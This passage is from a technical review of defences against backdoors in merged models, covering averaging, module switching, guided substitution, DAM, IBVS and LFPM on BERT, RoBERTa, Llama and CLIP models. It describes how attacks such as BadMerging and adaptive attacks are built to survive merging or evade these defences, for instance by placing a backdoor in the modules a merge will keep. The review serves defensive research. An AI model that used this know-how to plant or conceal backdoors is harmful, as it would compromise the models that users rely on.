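| Without B and C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first case, the behaviour disappears only when C is missing, so the merging party should reject C or examine it more closely. In the second, it disappears when either B or C is missing, so the test correctly identifies the pair but does not show who is to blame. Both suppliers may be malicious, or B's supplier may be honest and C's may have built a model that misbehaves when combined with almost any other.

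The test fails in the third case because either model can produce the behaviour without the other. Removing one leaves the result at 40, so no supplier looks responsible. The merging party has to remove both at once. Ten models have 45 possible pairs to leave out, which brings the total number of merges to 56. That is still practical for a single test, and it is necessary only when the full merge misbehaves and no single removal stops it. Three interchangeable causes would require leaving out three models at a time.

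A weakness in the base model can produce the same pattern as the third case, but the base model's score of 2 makes that unlikely here.

A sharp drop can have causes other than a backdoor. If the merged model writes insecure code but stops when the programming model is left out, the new merge may just have lost the ability to write code. The merging party should check that the skill is still there, or replace the suspected model with a clean one for the same task. Small differences are also weak evidence. If the true rate is 40%, the measured rate will typically vary by about five points between sets of 100 requests, so all the merges should receive the same requests.

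Leave-one-out merges help locate the source of a behaviour only if the merging party already has a test that the full merge fails. This is their greatest limitation, because if the behaviour depends on an unknown trigger, the full merge and all ten reduced merges may pass.

### Related methods

The closest published method removes parts of models instead of whole models. *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) merges pairs of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. For each block of layers, it removes one supplier's contribution and compares the full and reduced merges on clean inputs and on inputs with a fixed disturbance, such as a patch or texture. A contribution looks suspicious if the disturbance greatly increases its effect and the effect points in the same direction at different merging ratios.

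This comparison needs no trigger, which would help with the main limitation of leave-one-out merges. Zhang, Guo and colleagues also test merges at ratios of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25, because a test at the planned ratio alone may miss effects that depend on the merge weights. When they reduce one model's contribution, they leave the other coefficients unchanged. In one experiment, the ASR was zero with this rule and 100% when they rescaled the coefficients to add up to 1 again.

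The experiment does not show that the scores identify the right supplier. Both models had backdoors, so it could not test whether the scores would clear an honest supplier. Reducing randomly chosen blocks by the same amount also brought the attack success rate to zero, though the images were sometimes worse.

*FedGT* (2023) tests groups of participants in federated learning, where privacy rules can prevent the server from seeing individual updates. The server examines the combined model of each of several overlapping groups, works out which participants best explain the suspicious results, and removes them. In experiments on three image datasets, this method could identify malicious participants. Leave-one-out merges are also overlapping groups, each containing every model but one. But group testing usually assumes that one malicious member is enough to make a group fail, which is not true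 of models that misbehave only in combination.

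## Merging in ways that suppress a backdoor

The merging party can choose a merging method that weakens backdoors whichever model they are in, without having to trace them to a supplier. Such methods need extra material, usually more models for the same task or unlabelled data from every task.

### Averaging models of the same task

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed ordinary weight averaging as a defence. Someone who distrusts a model collects others fine-tuned from the same base model for the same task, and averages their weights with the suspect model's. The other models may have backdoors too, as long as their triggers are different.

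Averaging dilutes each backdoor but not the skill that all the models share. In an average of five models, each has a coefficient of 0.2, and the other four behave like clean models for any one trigger because nobody trained them to respond to it.

The main experiments used BERT-base, a small language model, on four datasets. The tasks were to label film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), identify offensive posts (OLID), sort news articles by topic (AG News), and decide whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). Arora and colleagues planted five kinds of backdoor by poisoning 20% of the training data. The table shows the ASR on SST-2 in per cent.

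| Trigger | Backdoored model | Averaged with one clean model | Average of all five backdoored models | The same five plus a clean model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

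Averaging five backdoored models suppressed the backdoors better than averaging one of them with a clean model. The number of models mattered more than whether they were clean, because each model in a five-model average has a coefficient of 0.2, which dilutes its backdoor much more than the 0.5 in a two-model average.

Across the four datasets, averaging all six models lowered the mean ASR from 95% to 26%, a 73% reduction that is close to the roughly 75% Arora and colleagues report. Clean models had a mean ASR of 20%, so the backdoors account for only about 6 of the remaining 26 points. Averaging removed 92% of the ASR above this clean baseline. The baseline matters most on OLID, where the ASR was still 50% after averaging but a clean model already scored 42%. The attacker's label there is "not offensive", so every offensive post that a clean model misses counts as a successful attack.

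Accuracy hardly changed, and the results were similar for RoBERTa-large, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The share of poisoned training data made little difference either. With the synonym trigger on SST-2, the ASR after averaging was 27% with 1% of the data poisoned and 32% with 20% poisoned. Fisher merging and TIES gave almost the same average ASR as plain averaging.

Finding models trained on the same dataset may be difficult, so Arora's group also averaged the SST-2 models with clean ones trained on other reviews. With the rare-word trigger, the ASR was 99.5% after adding a model trained on IMDB film reviews, 85% with one trained on Yelp reviews and 78% with one trained on Amazon reviews. A clean SST-2 model at the same coefficient of 0.5 had lowered it to 59%. Adding the IMDB, Yelp and Amazon models together lowered it to 13%, so dilution depends on what the other models learned as well as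 on how many there are.

### Where averaging falls short

An attacker can strengthen a backdoor by training the backdoored model for longer. Arora and colleagues averaged one backdoored model with one clean model and varied the number of passes each made over its training data. The ASR was 67% when the backdoored model had made nine passes and the clean one three, much higher than in the other combinations. Longer training probably moves the weights further, which offsets some of the dilution. The effect was much smaller when they averaged six models with varying amounts of training.

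Later researchers also got weaker results with fewer models. In *Cut the Deadwood Out*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged backdoored RoBERTa-large models for SST-2 with a single IMDB model, and the ASR remained between 56% and 84%. When they averaged AG News models with a single BBC News model, it was between 78% and 98%. The 75% reduction therefore applies to averages of about six models for one task, and the merging party shouldn't expect it from two.

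A more serious problem is that nobody designed Arora's five attacks to survive merging. BadMerging still worked on many inputs when Pawlak and colleagues averaged ten models, because all ten shared the base model's weakness. Chen's group built dormant backdoors that are even worse for this defence, because merging activates them.

The triggers must also be unrelated. If two of six models carry the same backdoor, their coefficients add up to a third, so the merged model receives twice as much of the backdoor as it would from one model. One attacker can upload several models under different names, and honest suppliers can unknowingly train on the same poisoned public dataset. The merging party should therefore look for models with different publishers and different training data, rather than only counting models.

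The number of models available to merge depends on the task. Tong and colleagues counted 262 BERT-base models on Hugging Face trained on SST-2, a popular benchmark, but a specialised task may have only one or two. A merge covering six tasks would need several models for each.

### Switching modules instead of averaging them

Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, aim to get more protection from fewer models. They treat a backdoor as a shortcut that runs through several parts of a network. Different backdoored models rarely have the shortcut in the same place, so a network assembled from parts of two models may contain only fragments of each shortcut.

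The parts, or modules, are weight matrices. Each of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers has six modules, four in the attention mechanism and two in the MLP, for a total of 144. Averaging combines all the models' versions of each module, while module switching takes each module whole from a single model.

Li and colleagues justify this with a simplified two-layer network. Suppose two models give different outputs for the same input. Let a be the part of the difference that comes from their first layers and b the part that comes from their second layers, ignoring a small interaction between the layers. The averaged model's output lies halfway between theirs, so its distances from them add up to |a + b|. A switched model, with the first layer of one and the second layer of the other, has distances that add up to |a| + |b|, which is never smaller. For example, if a is 3 and b is −2, the distances add up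 to 1 for the averaged model and 5 for the switched model.

Li's group concludes that switching suppresses backdoors more strongly than averaging, but a merged model that is further from two backdoored models does not necessarily have a weaker backdoor. Suppose, in a simplified two-layer network, that each layer contributes half of one model's response to its trigger. A switched model keeps one layer's half, and an averaged model also keeps half of the response. Switching has an advantage only if the second half of the backdoor needs the first to work. This is plausible in a real network, where each layer processes the output of the one before, but it takes experiments to show it.

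The merging party needs a plan that assigns a source model to each module. Li and colleagues score possible plans with five rules:

- A penalty for neighbouring modules from the same model within a layer.
- A penalty for connected modules from the same model in consecutive layers.
- A penalty for modules from the same model that are linked by a connection that skips layers, halved for each additional layer between them.
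- A penalty for using one model much more than another.
- A reward for varying the combination from layer to layer.

A search starts with random plans, makes small changes to the better ones and keeps those with the highest scores. The score depends only on the architecture, so the search never runs the models, and its result can be reused for every later merge with that architecture. One search for two models took 2.6 hours on a desktop processor.

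Each plan for two models produces two candidates, since the merging party can swap the models' roles. To choose between them, the method uses 20 to 50 clean examples per class. For each class, it adjusts a random input until the model predicts that class, then compares the input's internal features with those of real examples from other classes. The class with the largest difference is the suspected target. The method then picks the candidate whose features on clean examples are furthest from those of the adjusted input for the suspected class. Suspecting the wrong class would make the choice between the two candidates less reliable, but it would not lead the method to reject an honest supplier.

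### Results of module switching

Li and colleagues tested ten pairs of RoBERTa-large models on each of three datasets. In six pairs, both models had backdoors, each with a different trigger. In the other four, one model was clean. The task in MNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the average ASR across the ten pairs, in per cent.

| Dataset | Clean model | Averaging | Module switching |
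|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.9 | 35.4 | 27.5 |
| MNLI | 22.1 | 49.2 | 44.8 |
| AG News | 1.0 | 47.6 | 38.7 |

Without a defence, the backdoored models had average ASRs of about 99% or more on these datasets. Module switching had a lower ASR than averaging in 24 of the 30 pairs, but the backdoors were still far more effective than on a clean model. In one of the best results, Li's group combined a clean SST-2 model with one that responded to rare words, and the ASR was 39% after averaging and 12% after switching. The worst result was on AG News, where a sentence-structure trigger worked 48% of the time after switching and 36% after averaging.

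The same experiments show that DARE can suppress one backdoor while leaving another intact. In one AG News merge, it reduced the synonym backdoor's ASR to 1.2% but left the fixed-sentence backdoor's at 99.6%. An average of about 50% would hide this difference, so the merging party should check the worst result as well as the mean.

With three backdoored models, switching lost most of its advantage over averaging. Across four combinations, the mean ASR was 13.8% for switching and 14.3% for averaging. Switching was slightly weaker in one combination (13.0%, against 11.5% for averaging), although Li and colleagues describe it as consistently stronger here. It is mainly useful when the merging party can find only one other model.

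The method also worked on image classifiers. In one merge on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the ASR was 18%, compared with 40% for averaging and 10% for a clean model. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the method lowered the ASR in all three merges, but accuracy was 0.5 to 4 points lower than with averaging.

An attacker who knows the plan could put the backdoor only in the modules that the merged model will take from the attacker's model. The merging party can respond by rerunning the search with another random seed. The plans from three such searches matched on only 10 of the 144 modules, and Li and colleagues found that the new plans still worked. This suggests that breaking up the network matters more than replacing particular modules. DiffSafeMerge's results with randomly chosen blocks also support this conclusion.

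Li's group also found that switching was better than averaging when several models shared a backdoor. However, each of its experiments combined models for the same classification task. When models have different tasks, taking a module from one supplier discards what the others learned in that module, so the merged model could lose whole skills. Whoever merges the models could instead switch modules among the models for each task first, then merge the results across tasks.

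### Replacing modules with the help of suspicious data

In *Cut the Deadwood Out*, Tong and colleagues propose guided module substitution. The method starts with a model that the merging party wants to keep and one other model for a similar task, called the proxy, and replaces only some of the first model's modules with the proxy's. The proxy does not have to be clean or particularly accurate.

The method chooses which modules to replace using two small sets of training examples. One is a random sample that represents clean data. The other contains examples on which the backdoored model is unusually confident, as it often is on poisoned examples. If the model still gives these suspicious examples their recorded labels, the backdoor is probably still working. The method scores each possible combination of modules, favoring low estimated ASR and high accuracy on the random sample. The weight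 given to accuracy is adjustable.

The 144 modules allow 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, too many to test, so the search proceeds in steps. It starts with every module replaced, which gives the proxy itself. At each step it restores the original weights in either one whole layer or one type of module across all the selected layers, whichever improves the score most. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers and six types of module, so the first step has 30 options and the whole search needs at most 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 tests. The search stops after several steps without improvement and returns the best combination found.

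The table shows results for RoBERTa-large, in per cent. Each range covers four triggers: rare words, a fixed sentence, synonyms and sentence structure.

| Model | ASR, SST-2 | Accuracy, SST-2 | ASR, AG News | Accuracy, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 96.5–100 | 95.4–96.3 | 99.6–100 | 94.5–95.3 |
| Proxy | 4.3–13.7 | 89.1 | 1.5–3.4 | 70.2 |
| Average of the two | 56.2–84.4 | 92.5–95.2 | 78.0–97.8 | 93.9–94.4 |
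| Guided substitution | 1.9–10.4 | 91.2–92.5 | 2.4–6.5 | 90.4–92.6 |
| Clean | 2.2–16.5 | 95.9 | 0.5–1.9 | 95.4 |

Guided substitution brought the ASR close to that of a clean model on both datasets, which neither averaging nor switching achieved with a single partner. AG News is the better evidence, because the combined model was at least 20 points more accurate than the proxy. On SST-2, the proxy already had a low ASR and was only 2 to 3 points less accurate than the combined model, so someone who had both models could have used the proxy and lost little. The method also worked on SST-2 with Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, with ASRs between 3.5% and 16.4%.

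The method still suppressed the original backdoor when the proxy had a backdoor of its own, provided the two triggers were different. When the proxy's trigger was a certain sentence structure, the attack success rate (ASR) for the original rare-word trigger was 4.5%. When both models had the same trigger, the ASR was 100%, because the replacement modules carried the same backdoor.

Tong and colleagues assume that the defender trained the backdoored model and has at least a small part of its training set, such as 1%. But under the usual threat model, the merging party has none of the suppliers' training data. It could ask a supplier for a sample, but a malicious supplier would send only clean examples, and the search would then have no evidence of the backdoor. The method is better suited to a supplier that discovers poison in its own training data and wants to repair the model before contributing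 it.

The data does not have to be sorted accurately. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at about 5% or below with up to 70% poison in the supposedly clean sample. On AG News, it rose to 99.8% when the share of poison reached 80%. On SST-2, the ASR stayed low, but once the share reached 60%, accuracy fell to 89.1%. This matches the proxy's own accuracy, so the search had probably kept very little of the original model.

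### How Defense-Aware Merging works

The methods described so far need several models for the same task. Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), from Yang and colleagues, can merge models for different tasks with only one model per task. Like adaptive merging, it requires unlabelled inputs from all the tasks. DAM learns the merging coefficients and which weights to reset to their base-model values.

It marks those weights with a mask, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each weight. DAM multiplies every task vector by the mask before merging. Where the mask is 1, the fine-tuned changes remain, and where it is 0, the merged model keeps the base model's weight. DAM then divides the masked vectors by the mask's average value so that the remaining changes make up for the missing ones, much as DARE does.

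In the example with three weights, supplier C changed the third weight by 0.9. Suppose the mask is 1 for the first two weights and 0 for the third. Its average is 2/3, so DAM multiplies the remaining changes by 1.5. With a coefficient of 0.5, the merged model has the weights 1.3, 1.7 and −1.0, compared with 1.2, 1.8 and −0.5 before. The mask removes C's large change, along with the changes that the honest suppliers A and B made to the same weight. DAM applies the same mask to every supplier's changes, so it never identifies a malicious supplier.

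In principle there are two masks. The task-shared mask M₁ removes changes that make the tasks interfere with one another, and the backdoor-detection mask M₂ removes changes that seem to belong to a backdoor. DAM looks for the masks that minimise this sum over all tasks:

L(merge with M₁, inputs) + α × L(merge with M₁ and M₂, inputs + Δ)

L is the average entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ p ln p, where each p is the predicted probability of one class. With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while three equal probabilities give 1.10. Entropy is low when the model is confident, and calculating it requires no labels. The first term therefore favours a merged model that is confident on ordinary inputs, and confidence usually correlates with accuracy.

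The second term deals with the unknown trigger. Δ is a perturbation, a small pattern that DAM creates for each task and adds to all of that task's images. Yang and colleagues rely on earlier findings that triggers shift a backdoored model's internal features in a fairly uniform direction, wherever the trigger appears in an image, and that an artificial perturbation can produce a similar shift. Weights that are especially sensitive to the perturbation are therefore likely to belong to the backdoor. α sets how much this term counts relative to the first.

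DAM cannot find the best masks, coefficients and perturbations all at once, so it improves them in turn. Each round has four steps:

1. DAM applies the current mask to the task vectors, rescales them and merges them.
2. It adjusts the merging coefficients to lower the entropy on a batch of ordinary inputs from each task.
3. It merges again with the new coefficients and adjusts the perturbations, which start at zero in every round, to lower the entropy on perturbed inputs. A limit on their size is meant to keep them small.
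4. It takes new batches, calculates both terms of the sum and adjusts the mask to reduce them.

In practice, Yang's group uses the same mask for M₁ and M₂ to simplify this. Both terms then act on a single set of numbers, one favoring performance and the other safety.

The second term, as written, doesn't require predictions to stay the same when DAM adds the perturbation, though a user would want them to. DAM chooses first the perturbation and then the mask to make predictions on the perturbed inputs more confident. But a working trigger also produces confident predictions, so a merged model that confidently gave every perturbed picture the attacker's class would score very well on this term. This weakness may be one reason why DAM's effect is modest.

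Yang and colleagues also argue that DAM reaches an optimal balance, where safety cannot improve without a loss of performance. They assume that both terms are convex, which roughly means that they have no separate valleys where the search could get stuck. The losses of deep networks are not convex, so the argument does not guarantee this balance in a real merge.

Returning weights to their base-model values also helps only if the base model is safe, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. If the base model has a weakness that an inherent trigger exploits, the mask can expose more of that weakness, as TIES did in Zhang's experiments.

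### How much DAM reduces a backdoor

The main test merges six CLIP models, two of which, those for RESISC45 and EuroSAT, carry TrojViT backdoors. The most accurate merging method without a backdoor defence was Concrete AM, which learns a coefficient for each layer and a mask to reduce interference. The table compares its results with DAM's, in per cent.

| | Separate clean models | Concrete AM | DAM |
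|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 91.19 | 85.93 | 85.23 |
| ASR, RESISC45 | 42.11 | 45.98 | 43.38 |
| ASR, EuroSAT | 24.37 | 95.67 | 85.56 |
| ASR, average of these two | 33.24 | 70.83 | 64.47 |
| ASR, average of all six | 24.78 | 37.66 | 35.77 |

DAM weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and the ASR on the two attacked tasks by 6.4 points, about a sixth of the excess over clean models. On EuroSAT, the trigger still worked on more than five in six pictures. The ASR on SVHN, whose model was clean, was slightly higher with DAM (47%) than with Concrete AM (45%). Fisher merging, which has no defence, had a lower ASR on the attacked tasks than DAM did (60%), but its average accuracy was only 76%.

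Part of the high ASR on EuroSAT may not come from the EuroSAT model's backdoor. In another merge, where the MNIST and Cars models had backdoors but the EuroSAT model was clean, the ASR on EuroSAT was still 57% with DAM. Undefended AdaMerging gave 57% to 60% in three merges with a clean EuroSAT model and different backdoored ones. Merging itself seems to make EuroSAT pictures easy to misclassify. If so, the EuroSAT backdoor accounts for about 28 of the 61 points by which DAM's ASR exceeds that of a separate clean model. DAM's failure to remove the backdoor then looks less severe, but users would still face the full 86% ASR.

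DAM did better with four backdoored models, the first two plus MNIST and Cars. Its ASR on the attacked tasks was 34.0%, compared with 44.5% for Concrete AM and 22.4% for clean models, and its accuracy was again 0.7 points lower. However, AdaMerging, also undefended, was safer than Concrete AM, with an ASR of 41.6%, which reduces DAM's advantage from 10.6 points to 7.7. EuroSAT remained at 83%.

The larger ViT-L/14 model was less vulnerable to begin with. When two models were backdoored, the ASR on their tasks was 25.2% with Concrete AM and 22.8% with DAM, compared with 9.4% for clean models. DAM also lowered the ASR from 66% to 58% when one of the two backdoors came from a different attack, BadViT.

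Yang and colleagues left out one or both masks to see what each contributes. The table shows average accuracy and ASR over all six tasks.

| Masks | Accuracy, two backdoored | ASR, two backdoored | Accuracy, four backdoored | ASR, four backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85.47 | 37.08 | 85.61 | 40.71 |
| Task-shared only | 85.93 | 37.66 | 86.59 | 44.83 |
| Backdoor-detection only | 80.25 | 37.04 | 80.15 | 40.12 |
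| Both | 85.23 | 35.77 | 85.86 | 36.06 |

The task-shared mask alone improved accuracy but made the merge less safe, especially with four backdoored models. The backdoor-detection mask alone reduced accuracy by more than 5 points and barely lowered the ASR, so the benefit comes from combining the two masks. With two backdoored models, the combination lowered the average ASR by only 1.3 points compared with learning the coefficients alone.

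Yang and colleagues also added BadMerging to the attack. The average ASR rose by 0.6 points with two backdoored models and by 1.1 points with four, and they conclude that DAM defends against BadMerging. The conclusion holds only if they measured the ASR with BadMerging's own trigger. If the test pictures carried the TrojViT triggers, the ASR would probably change little even if BadMerging had worked perfectly. The result is also surprising because DAM leaves the base model's weakness in place.

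### Adding clean models to a merge of several tasks

Yang and colleagues compared DAM with averaging in a setting that suits both. For each task with a backdoored model, they added a clean model for the same task, so the merge with two backdoored models grew from six models to eight. The table shows accuracy and ASR averaged over all six tasks.

| Merge | Method | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
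| Two backdoored, four clean | DAM | 85.23 | 35.77 |
| The same plus two clean | Averaging | 83.81 | 29.51 |
| The same plus two clean | DAM | 85.79 | 24.52 |
| Four backdoored, two clean | DAM | 85.86 | 36.06 |
| The same plus four clean | Averaging | 81.11 | 33.58 |
| The same plus four clean | DAM | 86.81 | 27.11 |

DAM was safer and more accurate than averaging when both merged the same models, but adding clean models made a larger difference than the choice of method. With two backdoored models, adding clean models lowered DAM's ASR by 11 points, to about the same level as separate clean models (24.8%), whereas switching from averaging to DAM lowered ASR by 5 points. Averaging with the added clean models also had a lower ASR than DAM without them.

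Yang's group knew which tasks to reinforce because it had planted the backdoors. A merging party would not know, so it would have to find a second model for every task, and a merge of six models would become a merge of twelve. It also could not be sure that the second models were clean. Arora's results suggest that a second backdoored model would still help if its trigger was different, so the most useful addition is a model from an unrelated supplier, trained on different data. If such models are available for only some tasks, the merging party could start with the tasks where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

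## Repairing the merged model

The merging party can also merge the models as usual and then repair the result. A repair changes only the merged model, whichever supplier caused the problem, and needs no spare models for each task. It may also fix a weakness in the base model, which rejecting a malicious supplier cannot do. Since the merging party doesn't know the trigger, the repair has to use a substitute for it.

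### Subtracting a known backdoor

Pawlak and colleagues propose Injection Backdoor Vector Subtraction (IBVS), in which the merging party makes a harmless backdoor of its own. It fine-tunes the base model twice on any suitable dataset, once normally and once with a simple trigger such as a white square. The difference between the two results is a backdoor vector, and the merging party subtracts a multiple of it from the merge:

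repaired weights = merged weights − subtraction weight × (weights with the known trigger − clean weights)

In the example with three weights, the merged model's weights are 1.2, 1.8 and −0.5, and supplier C's backdoor added 0.35 to the third. Suppose the known backdoor's vector is 0.1, 0 and 0.5. Subtracting half of it gives 1.15, 1.8 and −0.75, which removes 0.25 of the unwanted 0.35. It also shifts the first weight, which C's backdoor hadn't changed, and such shifts can reduce accuracy.

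The method works only if unknown backdoors change the weights in much the same direction as the known one. Pawlak's group measured cosine similarities of 0.50 to 0.67 between the backdoor vectors of BadMerging and BadNets. Part of this similarity may be an artefact, because two backdoor vectors computed with the same clean model could have a similarity of about 0.5 even if the backdoors were unrelated. Another experiment gives more direct support, because adding a small amount of a BadNets vector to a model made BadMerging's trigger more effective, so subtracting one might make it less effective.

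In the main test, each merge combined ten models for the same task, one of them backdoored, and the subtraction weight was 0.3. The table shows the ASR in per cent for two known triggers, a white square and a pattern from BadNets. The strengthened attack is a version of BadMerging that Pawlak's group built to survive merging better.

| Attack | Task | No repair | White square | BadNets pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
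| BadMerging | CIFAR100 | 27.3 | 20.7 | 16.6 |
| BadMerging | ImageNet100 | 84.0 | 66.8 | 65.3 |
| Strengthened | CIFAR100 | 97.2 | 94.7 | 89.2 |
| Strengthened | ImageNet100 | 99.99 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

IBVS never reduced accuracy by more than 0.4 points, but it barely affected the strengthened attack. A subtraction weight of 0.5 worked better against ordinary BadMerging, lowering the attack success rate to 11% on CIFAR100 and 51% on ImageNet100 while reducing accuracy by about 0.7 points. The ImageNet100 result varied widely between target classes, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

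At this higher weight, the strengthened attack's success rate on CIFAR100 reportedly fell from 97% to 65%. However, the published table lists the same results after repair, including the standard deviations, for a weaker version of the attack. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, so the 65% figure is unreliable.

Pawlak and colleagues describe IBVS as a simple baseline for further research rather than a finished solution.

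### A less favourable second test

Zhu and colleagues tested IBVS on a merge of six CLIP models, each for a different task. The CIFAR100 model carried a BadMerging backdoor aimed at Cars196, the car-recognition task. IBVS lowered the ASR from 98.4% to 64.2%, but average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 42.9%, about 50 times the loss in Pawlak's main test.

One reason is the subtraction weight. Zhu's group tried several values and used 2.0, nearly seven times Pawlak's 0.3. On ImageNet100, Pawlak's merges lost 0.4 points at a weight of 0.3 and 0.7 points at 0.5. Extending those two results in a straight line gives a loss of only about 3 points at 2.0, so the weight alone explains the difference only if the damage grows much faster at high weights. The two weights are also not exactly comparable, because Zhu's group trained its known backdoor on a different dataset and the resulting vector may have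 a different length.

Zhu's merge probably needed a larger subtraction because it contained more of the backdoor. Merges of different tasks usually have higher coefficients than the 0.1 in Pawlak's merge of ten, and their task vectors barely disturb the backdoor. Pawlak's group published no IBVS results for such merges.

Accuracy is also easier to damage when the merged models perform different tasks. All ten models in Pawlak's merge supplied the same skill, but each skill in Zhu's merge came mainly from one model, and merging had already weakened it.

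The remaining ASR of 64% is lower than the clean Cars196 model's 79%, so most of it may have come from the base model's own weakness. The trigger would still work on users' models most of the time.

Other results from Zhu's group show that the method is unpredictable. In one merge with a LoBAM backdoor, IBVS lowered the ASR from 99.8% to 9.1%, about the level of a clean model, but also reduced accuracy by 6 points. On the larger ViT-L/14 model, it raised BadMerging's ASR from 85% to 90%. A merging party cannot measure the ASR, so it could not tell whether IBVS had lowered or raised it.

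Zhu's group did not invent IBVS, so this test is independent, but the group had a stake in the result because it was comparing IBVS with its own method.

### How LFPM works

Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), which Zhu and colleagues published in June 2026, trains an extra model to counteract the backdoor and blends it into the merged model. The merging party needs the merged model, the base model and a set of labelled pictures, which do not have to come from the merged tasks. Zhu's group used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet.

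LFPM relies on cross-task linearity, a regularity in models fine-tuned from the same base. When the weights of two such models are blended, the features inside the network blend in nearly the same proportion:

features of the blended model ≈ (1 − α) × features of the first + α × features of the second

Here α is the share of the second model in the blend. If a feature of a picture is 2 in the first model and 6 in the second, a model with weights halfway between them should give about 4. LFPM therefore trains the counteracting model for its effect on the blend by running both models on the same picture and mixing their features, which avoids building a new blend at every step.

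The method has five steps:

1. LFPM splits the features. CLIP's smaller vision model describes each picture with 512 numbers. LFPM learns 16 directions in this space that are of little use for recognising the correct class, while the rest of the features are still enough to classify the picture. It treats the 16 directions as the adversarial part, where a trigger's effect is likely to appear, and everything else as the clean part.
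2. It learns a visual prompt, a small set of numbers that the network receives together with each picture. The prompt should change the adversarial part of the merged model's features as much as possible, and in a similar way for every picture, as a trigger does. It should leave the clean part of the base model's features alone.
3. It fine-tunes a copy of the base model to classify pictures correctly with and without the prompt. It then merges this copy with the merged model, so that the counteracting model starts with some of the suppliers' skills.
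4. It alternates between two tasks. First it finds the small change to the prompt that does the most damage to predictions from the mixed features. Then it trains the counteracting model to classify the pictures correctly despite that change, and also without any prompt.
5. It blends the two task vectors, giving the counteracting one a weight of α and the merged one a weight of 1 − α, and adds the result to the base model.

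LFPM uses a prompt in place of the reconstructed triggers in Neural Cleanse. It needs only one prompt for all classes, and that prompt must disturb the features in a similar way to the real trigger, without having to resemble it.

The method's theory is weaker than its results. Zhu and colleagues derive the split in step 1 from a proof that a harmless disturbance must lie outside all the directions the classifier uses. But a disturbance entirely outside those directions could not change the classifier's answer, so a working trigger can fit this description only approximately.

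Cross-task linearity also has limits. The possible error in the mixed features is at most

α(1 − α)/2 × curvature × squared distance between the two models

where curvature measures how sharply the network's response bends along the line between them. The first factor is 0.125 at α = 0.5 and only 0.045 at α = 0.9, so blends close to one of the models are safer. Zhu's group therefore trained the counteracting model on blends with α between 0.9 and 1. After training, linearity held only from about α = 0.6 upwards, yet the group used α = 0.5 for the final blend against BadMerging. LFPM's success at that setting is an experimental finding that cross-task linearity does not fully explain.

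### How well LFPM works

Zhu and colleagues compared LFPM with IBVS and three other repairs:

- SAU (Shared Adversarial Unlearning), from 2023, looks for small changes to pictures that mislead both the backdoored model and a copy under repair, then trains the copy to resist them.
- SAM (Sharpness-Aware Minimization) trains a model to stay accurate when its weights change slightly in the most harmful direction.
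- PAM works similarly but calculates its updates at points between the original weights and the current ones.

The table shows the ASR on Cars196 and the average accuracy over six tasks, in per cent. The adaptive attack is a version of BadMerging that Zhu's group designed to defeat LFPM.

| Repair | BadMerging: ASR | Accuracy | LoBAM: ASR | Accuracy | Adaptive attack: ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
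| None | 98.4 | 63.6 | 86.1 | 58.4 | 100.0 | 62.7 |
| IBVS | 64.2 | 42.9 | 8.6 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 44.0 |
| SAU | 63.0 | 47.0 | 7.3 | 49.2 | 99.2 | 54.9 |
| SAM | 10.0 | 40.6 | 3.2 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 41.1 |
| PAM | 4.4 | 46.7 | 3.1 | 52.2 | 18.1 | 49.1 |
| LFPM | 0.5 | 58.7 | 3.8 | 54.5 | 2.4 | 57.1 |

Against BadMerging, LFPM had the lowest ASR and the highest accuracy of the five repairs. It also cut the share of answers that the trigger changed on the other five tasks from 70% to 10%.

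An ASR of 0.5% is far below the 79% of a clean Cars196 model. LFPM therefore cancelled the malicious supplier's contribution and also made the merged model resistant to a trigger that works on an honest supplier's model. This resistance may be specific to the triggers tested, because Zhu's group did not search for new ones after the repair. Anyone with access to the repaired weights could run such a search.

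LFPM's advantage over SAM and PAM nearly disappears against LoBAM. However, Zhu's group trained both SAM and PAM on pictures with the prompt from LFPM's first two steps, rather than using them off the shelf. The good results of SAM and PAM therefore suggest that the prompt provides much of LFPM's benefit, and that the more complicated training afterwards adds little against LoBAM in this merge.

In a different combination of six tasks, the later steps made more difference. LoBAM's ASR was 27% with SAM, 29% with PAM and 11% with LFPM, compared with 10% for a clean model. Accuracy was about 71% after each of the three repairs. SAU, which lowered LoBAM's ASR to 7% in the first merge, left it at 97% in this one. It also left BadMerging's ASR at 100%.

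Zhu's group also removed parts of LFPM to see what each contributes. Without the split into clean and adversarial features, accuracy fell from 58.7% to 55.2% and the ASR rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. Removing the worst-case changes to the prompt raised the ASR only to 1.4%. The ASR rose most, to 40%, when the group removed two parts of the training in step 4: the use of several blends and a correction based on the merged model's own errors. However, this also improved accuracy to 61.6%.

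In these experiments, the full method had an attack success rate of 1.1% and changed 15% of answers on other tasks. In the main test, the figures were 0.5% and 10%. Small differences between the repairs may therefore be due to chance.

### Other merges and the cost of repair

LFPM gave similar results for other merging methods and a larger model. All the merges in the table had a BadMerging backdoor. DELLA is a variant of DARE that is more likely to drop small changes than large ones.

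| Merge | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 96.4 | 0.9 | 58.3 | 55.6 |
| TIES | 99.7 | 1.1 | 59.4 | 56.5 |
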